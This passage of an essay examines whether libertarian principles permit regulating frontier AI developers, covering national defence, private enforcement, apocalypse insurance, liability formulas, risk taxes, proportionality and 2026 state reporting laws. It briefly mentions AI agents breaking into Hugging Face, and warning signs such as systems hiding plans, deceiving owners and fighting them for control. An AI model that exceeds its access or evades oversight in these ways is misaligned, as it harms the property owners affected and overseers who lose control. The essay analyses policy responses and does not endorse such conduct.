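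Most of these difficulties for the libertarian arise only once an AI system is out of human control. While a company is still planning a training run, the state can identify who is creating the risk and stop the company without deciding whether the finished model would be a moral agent.

### Ball's argument from national defence

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, and also a conservative. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in May 2026, he writes that he opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and AI's effects on jobs. He also opposes pauses and bans on AI development, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. He makes one exception, for catastrophic risks from the misuse of advanced AI. His examples are cyberattacks on hospitals,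 banks and power plants, which he thinks current systems might already make possible, and biological weapons, which he expects to become a real problem soon.

One of his four reasons is that national defence is a central purpose of the state, so a threat of mass destruction is necessarily the state's business. The others are that catastrophes are very bad, that companies have too little incentive to prevent them, and that the government will get involved anyway. The argument from defence is attractive because libertarians can accept it without adopting a new principle. If the state may protect a hospital from a foreign missile, it may surely protect it from a foreign hacker who could do as much harm.

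But this doesn't by itself justify the rules Ball supports, because national defence gives the state a reason to resist attackers, whereas his rules would apply to the companies that build the models. An army's right to shoot back at an invader doesn't imply a right to inspect the factory that made the invader's boots. Nozick and Rothbard were least willing to restrain the maker of a product when the harm depended on someone else's decision to misuse it. On their principles, the defence argument supports spending money to secure power plants and catch hackers. To justify regulating developers, Ball has to rely on his other reasons or show that selling a model with dangerous abilities is itself reckless.

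Ball leaves out the danger that a system escapes its makers' control, though it would give him a stronger case against developers. No criminal would share the blame, so more of the responsibility would fall on the company. Ball leaves this case out because he doubts the facts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed why he thinks a superintelligence is fairly unlikely to become an enemy of humanity, which he sees as mainly a question of incentives. Someone who considers it more likely could accept everything Ball says about defence and extend it to AI systems themselves, since a state that may repel human attackers may presumably repel machines too.

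Ball reports that most libertarians who fear a government takeover of AI have responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist. He thinks this is a bad strategy that at best delays security officials from noticing how powerful the technology is. He would prefer that sceptics of state power define the state's role narrowly, and he proposes private institutions that would stand between the government and the leading companies. He supports his view by quoting the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants methods of interference that actually improve safety and give governments some control, "but not too much control".

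Anarchists reject the analogy with defence. The Mises Institute's *Can Government Regulate Artificial Super Intelligence?*, written in 2023 after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, describes the federal government as a "criminal sovereign". On this view, when officials say that AI threatens national security, they mean that it threatens their own power. The article also compares government attempts to control a superintelligence to trying to catch lightning in a bottle. This may well be true of a superintelligence that already exists, but it is no objection to stopping a company from building one. If nobody could control the result, the company is taking an even greater risk with other people's lives.

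A more moderate doubt concerns the public-goods argument for defence. An essay quoted by 200-Proof Liberals (2020) argues that good government is itself a public good, since voters benefit from other people's careful votes even if they vote badly themselves. So people who won't voluntarily pay for clean air also won't do the work needed to get a government that provides it. This is a good reason to expect states to provide defence badly, but it does not show that private groups would do better.

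### Why not private enforcers?

If a training run violates everyone's rights, and people may use force to prevent violations, it might seem that anybody may break into the data centre and stop it. Libertarians can't reply that only governments may use force, because they don't believe governments have any special moral status.

Nozick answers that people also have procedural rights. You may resist someone who tries to punish you by an unreliable or unfair method, even if you are guilty, because he is exposing you to a risk of undeserved harm. Nozick supports this with the principle that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held, you may not do it until you are in the best feasible position to find out whether the condition holds. A man who attacks a data centre after reading an alarming article has not met this requirement, so he acts wrongly even if the training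 run later turns out to be dangerous.

The problem is worse when there are many enforcers. Suppose 100 groups independently assess a harmless AI project, and each has a 2% chance of mistakenly deciding that it must use force. The chance that at least one group will attack is about 87%, compared with 2% for a single agency with the same error rate. If the single agency overlooks a dangerous project, however, nobody else will step in. But it can hear the developer's side and correct its procedures after a mistake, which is hard for 100 groups that act on their own.

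Procedural rights also protect developers from the state. A government that closed a company on the basis of a rumour would also be using an unreliable method, and the company could object on the same grounds. These rights do not automatically favour the state over a private body. If an independent evaluator understood AI systems better than any official, Nozick's principle would suggest that the official should consult the evaluator before using force. Even the dominant agency in his theory may use its strength only to prevent methods that are actually unreliable.

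Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, gives a different reason for preferring the law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he recalls learning as a child that taxation rests on the threat of a gun. He still accepts that law is a form of force, and that force is no less deadly when the state uses it. But in a well-run country, he argues, force comes from a few known sources, whose rules people can learn and obey. Someone who pays her taxes knows she won't be shot for tax evasion, but if any frightened citizen might attack her, she couldn't know how to stay safe.

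Yudkowsky also argues that private violence would not prevent extinction. If the head of an AI company tried to close it, the company would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to use. Shutting down 5% of AI research would therefore only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5% of humanity. This matters to a libertarian because force that has no prospect of defending anybody is just violence against the people it injures.

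Predictability doesn't make a law just, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He gives the example of peasants who must hand over two thirds of their harvest and get little in return. A gangster who charges every shop the same fee on the first of the month is also predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid trouble by paying him. So the argument shows that if somebody may use force against developers, a public law is a better way to do it than scattered attacks. The permission to use force has to come from the earlier steps about the risk that developers impose.

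An anarchist will add that private protection agencies could publish clear rules, and that nobody has agreed to obey the state's. Defenders of government often reply that people consent by choosing to live in its territory. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, this reply assumes what it needs to prove. Staying in someone's house can count as accepting his rules, because he owns the house. The state doesn't own the whole country, and it can't claim a right to expel people who reject its authority until it has shown that it has any.

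This seems a good objection to the argument from residence, but neither Nozick nor Yudkowsky relies on that argument. A stranger who knocks a revolver out of a player's hand needs no authority over him. If officials have reliable evidence that a training run is equally dangerous, they may stop it as the stranger could, whether or not anyone consented to be governed. The anarchist can concede this and still deny that the state may make taxpayers fund its inspectors, or forbid a competing agency that is just as reliable. Officials might be able to stop one reckless company on these terms, but running a permanent system of inspections on donations would be much harder.

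### Clients at home, danger everywhere

Nozick's state is a protection agency for the people in its territory. Such a state can protect them from burglars, but a model trained in one country could kill people in every country. Yudkowsky distinguishes products by whom they endanger. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, the matter is between them and the company. If it also endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, different cities can try different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks governments need to negotiate treaties. A ban that exempted Iceland, for example, would fail, because a superintelligence built there would be as dangerous as one built anywhere else.

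Asteroid deflection raises the same problem. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) notes that because deflection benefits all of humanity, whole countries can free ride on it. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if they alone paid for the rocket, about 96% of the people they saved would pay nothing. That is unfair, but paying may still be worthwhile for the taxpayers, since they would survive too.

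Deflecting an asteroid can also endanger foreigners. As a mission pushes the asteroid off course, the point where it would strike moves across the earth's surface until the asteroid misses the planet. If the mission failed halfway, an asteroid that was going to hit Europe might hit China instead. Marks imagines an American mission that moves the point of impact to Moscow, and a Russian government that threatens to retaliate. A state that raced to build its own powerful AI to protect its citizens from a rival's would similarly expose foreigners to a new risk. Those foreigners would have the same complaint against the state that its citizens have against a reckless company.

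A person's right not to be killed doesn't depend on where the killer is, so a territorial state may defend its citizens against a foreign training run that imposes a serious risk on them, as it may against a foreign missile. Foreigners have the same right against that state's own developers, and a government that protected a reckless company from them would be shielding an aggressor. How far states may go in enforcing a treaty is a separate question.

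A single minimal state for the whole world would avoid these conflicts, since everybody would be its client. But Marks notes one scholar's worry that a world authority with coercive powers could endanger democracy. Libertarians would also object that anyone who found such a government oppressive would have no other country to move to.

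## Could AI developers pay for the risk they impose?

A state could let a developer go ahead with a training run on condition that it pays for the danger, rather than banning the run or leaving it alone. Many economists recommend this approach when an activity harms outsiders. It appeals to libertarians because the company would still make the decision, and could proceed whenever the project was worth more than the damage. But extinction is hard to charge for, because nobody would be alive to receive a payment made afterwards.

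### Who bears the cost?

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a new system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Comparing the two requires a value for the lives at stake. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reports that US government agencies use about $10 million per life. This figure, the value of a statistical life, describes what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

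On that valuation, Weil's company imposes an expected loss of $80 billion on humanity to make an expected gain of $50 billion. But if 10,000 people own or run the company, their combined share of the expected loss is only $100,000 and the rest is an externality, so they have a strong financial reason to go ahead.

Safety is also a public good. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. It would be worth $8 billion to humanity but only $1 to each person, and everyone would benefit whether or not they contributed. Companies have the same problem because their safety research also helps rivals who didn't pay for it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil therefore expects most developers to spend too little on safety research even if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. He suggests prizes and government subsidies, though a strict libertarian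 would want donors to fund them.

### Why bargaining and lawsuits fail

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can deal with externalities by bargaining if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a factory's noise does £500 of harm to a neighbour, and a quieter machine costs £300. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the owner will buy the machine. If the owner has a right to make noise, the neighbour will offer him somewhere between £300 and £500 to buy it. The noise stops in both cases without a regulator.

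Bargaining works much less well between a developer and the whole of humanity. If everyone has a right not to face the risk, the developer needs the agreement of eight billion people. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone agreed would be about 1 in 3,000. People who didn't mind the risk would also have a reason to refuse at first, since each could block the project and hold out for most of the profit. If the developer has the right to go ahead instead, the public would have to pay it to stop, and each person would be tempted to let others pay.

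Lawsuits usually take the place of bargains that people can't make in advance. In most American cases a victim has to prove negligence, which Weil points out that courts interpret narrowly. They ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether his trip was worth the danger to others. A developer that ran all the standard tests would therefore probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the tests were inadequate. Weil would hold developers strictly liable, even if they had taken care, as courts already do with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

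Strict liability still can't deter a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it might cause. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion. If each death cost $10 million in damages, 150,000 deaths would bankrupt the company, and it would lose nothing more by killing a million people. Its shareholders could lose only what they had invested, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

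### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way around these problems that he thinks an uncompromising libertarian could accept. He begins with the example of a neighbour whose factory produces lead dust that threatens your child. A common libertarian answer is that the neighbour must pay for the damage, and that he will contain the dust or use another metal if the bill is large enough.

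Someone who might cause more damage than he can pay for should have insurance. Soares imagines a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing ten times more damage than they can pay for. If each contributes a tenth of what he has, the pool can cover one accident, the expected number. Someone who takes such a risk without insurance keeps the gains if it goes well and leaves other people with the losses if it doesn't, which Soares calls "theft with extra steps".

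Under Soares's "apocalypse insurance", an AI developer would pay every person it endangered in exchange for exposing them to the risk, and would have to stop if it couldn't afford to. The developer would have to pay in advance because ordinary insurance against extinction would never pay a claim, so an insurer would sell it for almost nothing. Soares compares this to planes, which have a tiny chance of crashing into the houses below. A staunch libertarian might want airlines to pay the residents a very small amount, which would also give the airlines a reason to fly safer planes.

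One reader objected that something that pays out in advance isn't insurance, and "price" would be a more accurate word. But the proposal suits extinction because it pays people first. Nozick wanted compensation to leave the victim no worse off in her own judgment, and only a payment made before the disaster has any chance of doing that.

Soares would set the premium by multiplying the probability of destroying the world by the value of everything humanity might achieve in the future, and he would let companies borrow against their expected success. Ideally, nobody would use violence to collect the money, but no civilised person would trade with a company that refused to pay. Another reader asked what would happen if a company built the AI anyway, and how anyone who stopped it would differ from a state.

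Soares offers all this as a principle and doubts that humanity could organise it. He instead supports a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states, until people understand what they are doing. He regards governments as a last resort and isn't confident that they would succeed. He means the payment proposal to show that libertarians can demand that developers pay or stop without making an exception to their principles.

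### What would it cost?

A simple version of the charge leaves out future generations and multiplies three numbers:

charge = probability of death × value of a statistical life × number of people exposed.

The table assumes $10 million per life, 340 million Americans and 8 billion people in the world. The last column compares the worldwide charge with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Sacra estimates was $80 billion at the end of October 2026.

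| Chance of extinction | Charge per person | Charge for the United States | Charge for the world | Years of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | $80 trillion | 1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $34 trillion | $800 trillion | 10,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $340 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 100,000 |

Anthropic could pay for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, at $10 a person, with a full year's revenue. The charge for any much larger risk would amount to a ban. The figure of $10 million per life is American, and people with less money would probably accept less. But even at $1 million per life, a 0.1% risk would cost a hundred years of revenue. Survey estimates of the danger cover all future AI, so a company would owe only part of the full amount for a single training run, though that part might still be far more than it could pay.

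The formula becomes less reliable as the probability rises. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death wouldn't necessarily accept $1 million for a 10% chance. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 90 points, counts death as zero, and thinks that no amount of money could raise her life above 100. To accept a 5% risk of death, she would need enough money to bring her life up to about 95 points if she survived. To accept a 10% risk, she would need enough to reach 100, and no amount of money could compensate her for a higher risk.

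The limit is lower for people who already have most of what money can buy. If the same woman rated her life at 98, she would refuse any payment for a risk above 2%. One of Soares's readers said he would currently take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but wouldn't take it for any sum if he already had $50 million. Since the developer has to satisfy everyone, one rich person who felt this way could stop the project.

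The developer also can't make everyone rich at once. Even the charge for a 1% risk is several times the world's annual output, so there would not be enough goods to buy with the money.

Another reader calculated a much smaller bill, about $100 billion a year. He used a 0.38% risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100, an estimate from superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. He valued the world at twenty times its annual output, or roughly $2,000 trillion, and divided the expected loss into 77 equal yearly payments. AI companies together might be able to pay that. But he left out the value of human lives, and acknowledged that the figure was therefore a vast underestimate. At $10 million a life, the same method gives nearly $4 trillion a year. Spreading the payments until 2100 also abandons the idea of paying in advance, since people killed in 2035 would have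 received only a small part of the money.

The same reader found a loophole. A company could promise that if it creates a superintelligence, it will keep 10% of the universe and give everyone else 90%, then pay its premium by raising everyone else's share to 91%. The extra 1% would be worth far more than $100 billion, yet nobody would be any safer. However, rules that forbid such promises might block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. Soares had already written in his proposal that the future isn't really the company's to give away. In his reply, he agreed that the proposal was underspecified.

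### Charging for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about AI than Soares is, and wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. His *Foom Liability* takes its name from "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson thinks that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as a system trying to hide its plans and failing. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would take precautions that also made the disaster less likely.

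He would hold them strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and set the damages (*D*) with a formula:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>.

*H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a number above zero, and *F*, a number above one. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

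Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 3. The agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably showed at least three of the signs: they acted as agents, had a wide range of abilities and had owners who failed to monitor them properly. If they did $2 million of harm, OpenAI would owe $12 million × 27, or $324 million. With no warning signs, it would owe $12 million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than Hanson, said he could see the policy helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A response also called *Foom Liability* says its author first saw the proposal as a near-total ban, but came to prefer it, with required insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion, to such a ban.

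Weil objects that Hanson's formula gives every sign equal weight, although some matter more than others and many come in degrees. He would instead ask juries to estimate how much worse things could have gone. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. In addition to compensating the victims for their losses, the developer would pay punitive damages for the disaster it had risked.

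Suppose the court finds that the system, when the developer released it, had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wiping out humanity and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected toll is 8,000 plus 100 deaths, which at $10 million each comes to $81 billion. If releasing the system had been certain to produce one such lawsuit, the damages should be $81 billion. If there was only a 10% chance of a lawsuit, they should be $810 billion, so that when the developer decides whether to release the system, it expects to pay $81 billion.

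No insurer would cover awards of that size. Weil told AXRP that policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. He acknowledges that his scheme depends on near misses being common. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. With a $10 billion limit, that is $10 trillion, or a million deaths. Covering extinction would take 8 million near misses for every extinction, so the scheme looks much better suited to catastrophes that humanity would survive. If near misses are rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a system, as drug companies do.

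American law would also have to change. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, courts hesitate to award punitive damages many times larger than the victims' losses. They also normally require malice or recklessness. Libertarians may like that nobody pays until someone has been hurt, but Rothbard would still object to charging a company for deaths that didn't happen.

### A tax on risk

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to outsiders. Because an AI developer would pay it before anything went wrong, it could cover extinction as well as smaller disasters.

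Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax but thinks a similar tax would work badly for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can set the tax by counting tons. But two AI models of the same size may pose very different risks, and a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. If officials could measure each model's danger accurately, they could tax that instead, but they could also just decide which models to allow.

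Who gets the money also matters to a libertarian. Apocalypse insurance pays the people at risk, who could in principle sell their consent, whereas a tax pays the government, which has no right to sell anyone's safety. The tax might make developers more careful, but it wouldn't compensate the people they endanger unless the government passed the money on, and even then those people would not have agreed to the price.

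### What is safety worth to people alive now?

Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the proceeds on safety research. He calculates how much spending would be worthwhile if AI is going to be developed anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doubts this was the ideal amount.

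In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years and would be 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

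Jones also gives an approximate test of whether to spend anything at all. Spending is worthwhile only if

*E* × *T* × *W* > 1,

where *E* is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of output. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending easily passes. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, *W* would fall to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

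Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero. The average is less informative than it looks, because it also depends on the ranges Jones chose, especially for how much spending reduces the risk, which is largely guesswork. Still, in about two thirds of the runs the best amount was at least 1% of output a year. For the United States that is more than $310 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2026), and Jones says the right amount is far larger than current spending.

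These results count only people alive now. Adding one future population the size of today's would raise the main figure from 15.8% to 29.5%. According to Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly show that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large government spending against existential risk even if it gives future generations no weight. A libertarian who denies that unborn people have rights can therefore still accept that reducing the risk is worth a great deal of money.

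But showing that safety is worth buying doesn't show that anyone may force people to buy it. Jones's model has one typical person, so it leaves out real taxpayers' disagreement about the danger. He also measures what people would pay to avoid a risk, while Soares asks how much they would have to be paid to accept it. A woman with $20,000 can't pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, but if she has a right not to face that risk, she may turn down an offer of $100,000 to accept it. If libertarians are correct that the people at risk hold this right, the charges in the table may be too low.

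### Would libertarians accept the bill?

Charging developers for the risk requires estimating its probability, and experts disagree about it. Soares suggests prediction markets, in which people bet money on what will happen. But nobody who bet on extinction could collect their winnings, so the market would probably understate the danger. Weil replies that regulators who write safety rules face an even harder task, because they need to know what would reduce the risk as well as how large it is. He also thinks requiring insurance would let cautious insurers restrain developers who underestimate the danger. That may work for insurable disasters, but not for extinction.

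The disagreement about probability may matter less than it seems, because even at LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, the charge would be $8 trillion, or a hundred years of Anthropic's revenue. A developer would need good evidence that the danger was far smaller than 0.01% to make the charge affordable.

Another worry is that nearly anything can count as an externality. Sasha Volokh has observed that some people's happiness depends on whether others take drugs, or on whether anyone develops the Grand Canyon. If people could charge others for whatever upset them, very little liberty would remain. One of Soares's readers feared that anyone who wanted to restrict a libertarian's freedom could invent an externality. A libertarian can reply that only some externalities warrant payment. A risk of death threatens something people have a right to, while a stranger's drug use doesn't. But to decide whom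 to charge, a libertarian then needs an account of which risks violate rights, and economics alone can't provide one.

Followers of Rothbard would reject charging developers for risk altogether, because they object to invasions of people's bodies and property, not to external costs in general. According to another of Soares's readers, Walter Block has argued that neither flying planes over houses nor running nuclear power stations violates anyone's rights, and a different libertarian writer advised people who fear falling planes to move somewhere safer. That advice doesn't help with human extinction, which nobody can escape by moving. Rothbard's position still leaves little room for a compulsory price. The developer owes nothing if training a dangerous model isn't an invasion, and if it is, each victim may insist that the training stop, however much the developer offers.

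Even libertarians who accept the charge would probably apply it only to some of the ways AI could go badly. One reader imagined AI systems that became better than people at every job and gradually outbid them for land and energy. If every sale was voluntary, most libertarians would say that these people had only lost a competition and that nobody owed them anything.

Developers can also point out that many of AI's benefits have no price. A company that helped to cure cancer would collect only part of the cure's value. Charging it for the risk while ignoring the rest of that value could discourage a project that would save more lives than it endangered. How much risk the benefits justify depends greatly on what they are. In earlier work, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. For people who gain little from extra consumption, the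 answer was 2% or less, but it rose to about 25% if AI also halved death rates. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner set a stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They conclude that even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, it would be worth developing only if a one-off risk of extinction was below 0.28%.

A libertarian doesn't have to settle that dispute, because benefits to one person don't compensate another for a risk. A patient hoping for a cure might accept the risk for nothing, but the developer would still owe her healthy neighbour whatever price he set. The unpriced benefits are a better argument for paying developers who cure diseases than for excusing them from compensating the people they put at risk.

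### Liability and insurance in late 2026

American lawmakers have considered only milder versions of these ideas. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including those that cause at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that had contributed to the model. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer could still be unable to pay the damages, and because victims could claim only after the harm, nobody could collect for extinction.

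Other proposals would reduce liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over similar disasters if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires companies to report risks, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the law doesn't focus on making them pay for harm.

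*Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande 2026) reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI after the break-ins of 2026. A week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. According to *United States* (Tam), Congress had passed none of the proposals for mandatory federal rules on frontier AI by late November.

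Insurers couldn't yet provide the cover that Hanson and Weil want to require. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says the largest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one specialist insurer said of cover for such liabilities that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, which at $10 million per life would cover five deaths. Insurers can survive one large loss, but *The coverage gap* explains that they fear a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.

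*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company, and that the rest of the industry could cover damages that would otherwise bankrupt one of them. Each developer would then have a financial reason to monitor its rivals' safety. Libertarians could welcome this if membership was voluntary, but would object to forcing a careful company to pay for a reckless one's disaster.

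In response to the insurance industry's difficulties, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of nuclear power companies. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, because a company that knows its losses are limited has less reason to prevent the largest disasters. A libertarian would also object to making taxpayers cover part of the cost of a danger that private companies had imposed on them.

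## How much coercion would these arguments allow?

A right to prevent harm permits only some ways of preventing it. If a stranger is about to play Russian roulette on you, you may knock the gun out of his hand, but you may not then burn down his house. Necessity forbids using more force than it takes to stop an attack. Proportionality also forbids force that is out of scale with the threatened harm, even if nothing milder would work, so a shopkeeper may not shoot a boy to stop him from running off with an apple.

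### Nozick's limit on defensive force

Nozick combines proportionality with a theory of punishment. Let *H* be the harm an attacker threatens and *r* his responsibility for it, from 0 for a sleepwalker to 1 for a robber who knows exactly what he is doing. In self-defence, you may do him harm up to

*f*(*H*) + *r* × *H*.

Nozick says only that *f*(*H*) rises with *H* and is at least as large as *H*. This term applies even to an attacker who is not to blame. The second term, *r* × *H*, is the punishment an attacker deserves, and you may in effect inflict some of it early.

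Suppose each attacker threatens 10 units of harm, and *f*(*H*) is twice *H*. You may do up to 20 units of harm to the sleepwalker and up to 30 to the robber. If stopping the robber takes 26, the 6 units above 20 count toward the 10 units of punishment he deserved, so a court may later impose only 4. If stopping him would take 35, you must retreat. If a shove that does 3 units of harm would stop him, you may do no more than that, because more would be unnecessary.

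### When the threatened harm is enormous

In Nozick's formula, *H* is the expected harm to one victim. A training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone would cause 80 million expected deaths in total, but *H* for each person is a 1% risk of death, or about $100,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. If *f*(*H*) equals *H* and the developer is blameless, one person could destroy $100,000 worth of the developer's property to protect herself, but not a $10 billion data centre.

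If victims may pool the force each is allowed to use, 100,000 of them together would be allowed to destroy the data centre. Each person's complaint against the training run doesn't depend on anyone else's, but justifying a great deal of force against it seems to require pooling. Nozick doesn't discuss pooling, but it seems reasonable, because the victims would be defending themselves against the same danger, not asking an innocent person to bear a loss for them.

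With pooling, proportionality hardly limits what people may do to the developer. No fine, closure or prison sentence is nearly as harmful as 80 million deaths, and even killing every engineer in the industry would be proportionate. Nearly all the limits on coercion must therefore come from the necessity requirement. Proportionality becomes a real limit when the risk is tiny. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, or $80,000, so closing a company worth billions to prevent it would be far out of proportion. The formula also covers only force against whoever creates the danger, so no value of *H*, however large, would justify harming the developer's cleaners or neighbours.

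Necessity is easy to apply when a shove stops an attack completely, but safety rules reduce risk by degrees. Suppose audits would cut the risk of a training run from 1% to 0.5%, licensing would cut it to 0.1%, and a ban would cut it to 0.01% (not zero, because a few people would break the law). Moving from licensing to a ban would prevent another 7.2 million expected deaths. Nothing milder would prevent them, so the ban seems necessary, and then so does anything harsher that would reduce the risk a little further.

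An argument from rights permits force only to prevent violations of rights, so it no longer justifies force once the remaining risk is too small to violate anyone's rights. Saner thought people must tolerate risks below 1 in 10 million a year. If licensing brought the risk below that level, a ban would be aggression against the developer, even if it could be expected to save some lives. The state could go further if licensing left the risk at 0.1%. A follower of Mill would instead stop adding restrictions when the next one would do more harm than good.

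Officials will rarely know these numbers, so they have a reason to start with mild measures, especially those that would show whether harsher ones are needed, provided there is time to learn from the results. The table lists seven measures, roughly from least to most coercive.

| Measure | Whose liberty it limits | Argument that best supports it | What a libertarian would demand in return |
|---|---|---|---|
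| Incident reporting | Developers | Harm principle | Protection for trade secrets and a short, clear list of incidents |
| Independent audits | Developers | Defence against imposed risk | Private auditors of the developer's choice |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers and their investors | Pricing | Premiums that reflect each developer's own risk |
| Licensing of large training runs | Developers, and customers who must wait | Defence against imposed risk | Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal |
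| Pause or ban | Developers, investors, customers and patients | Defence against imposed risk | Strong evidence, an expiry date and compensation for serious disadvantage |
| Treaty enforcement against other countries | Foreign developers and people near them | National defence | Clear warnings and protection for bystanders |
| General surveillance | Everyone | Catastrophe exception | Proof that nothing narrower would work |

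### Reports and audits

Several American states have adopted the mildest measures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, sets the same deadlines, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California gives developers 15 days to report.

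Mill would have had few objections to these rules, since he thought the state could require poison sellers to keep records of their customers. Rothbard would have objected, because he opposed forcing anyone to testify. But a farmer whose bull has escaped owes the village a warning, because his silence would prolong a danger he created. A developer that has lost control of a model has much the same duty to warn others.

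The duty to report may be too narrow to achieve much. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315, lists four kinds of incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so unless they had deceived OpenAI in this way, the company might not have had to report the break-in. A libertarian could more easily defend a duty to report it, since it had already violated someone's property rights.

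From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may forbid notes. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. These terms include much of what libertarians would ask for. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good.

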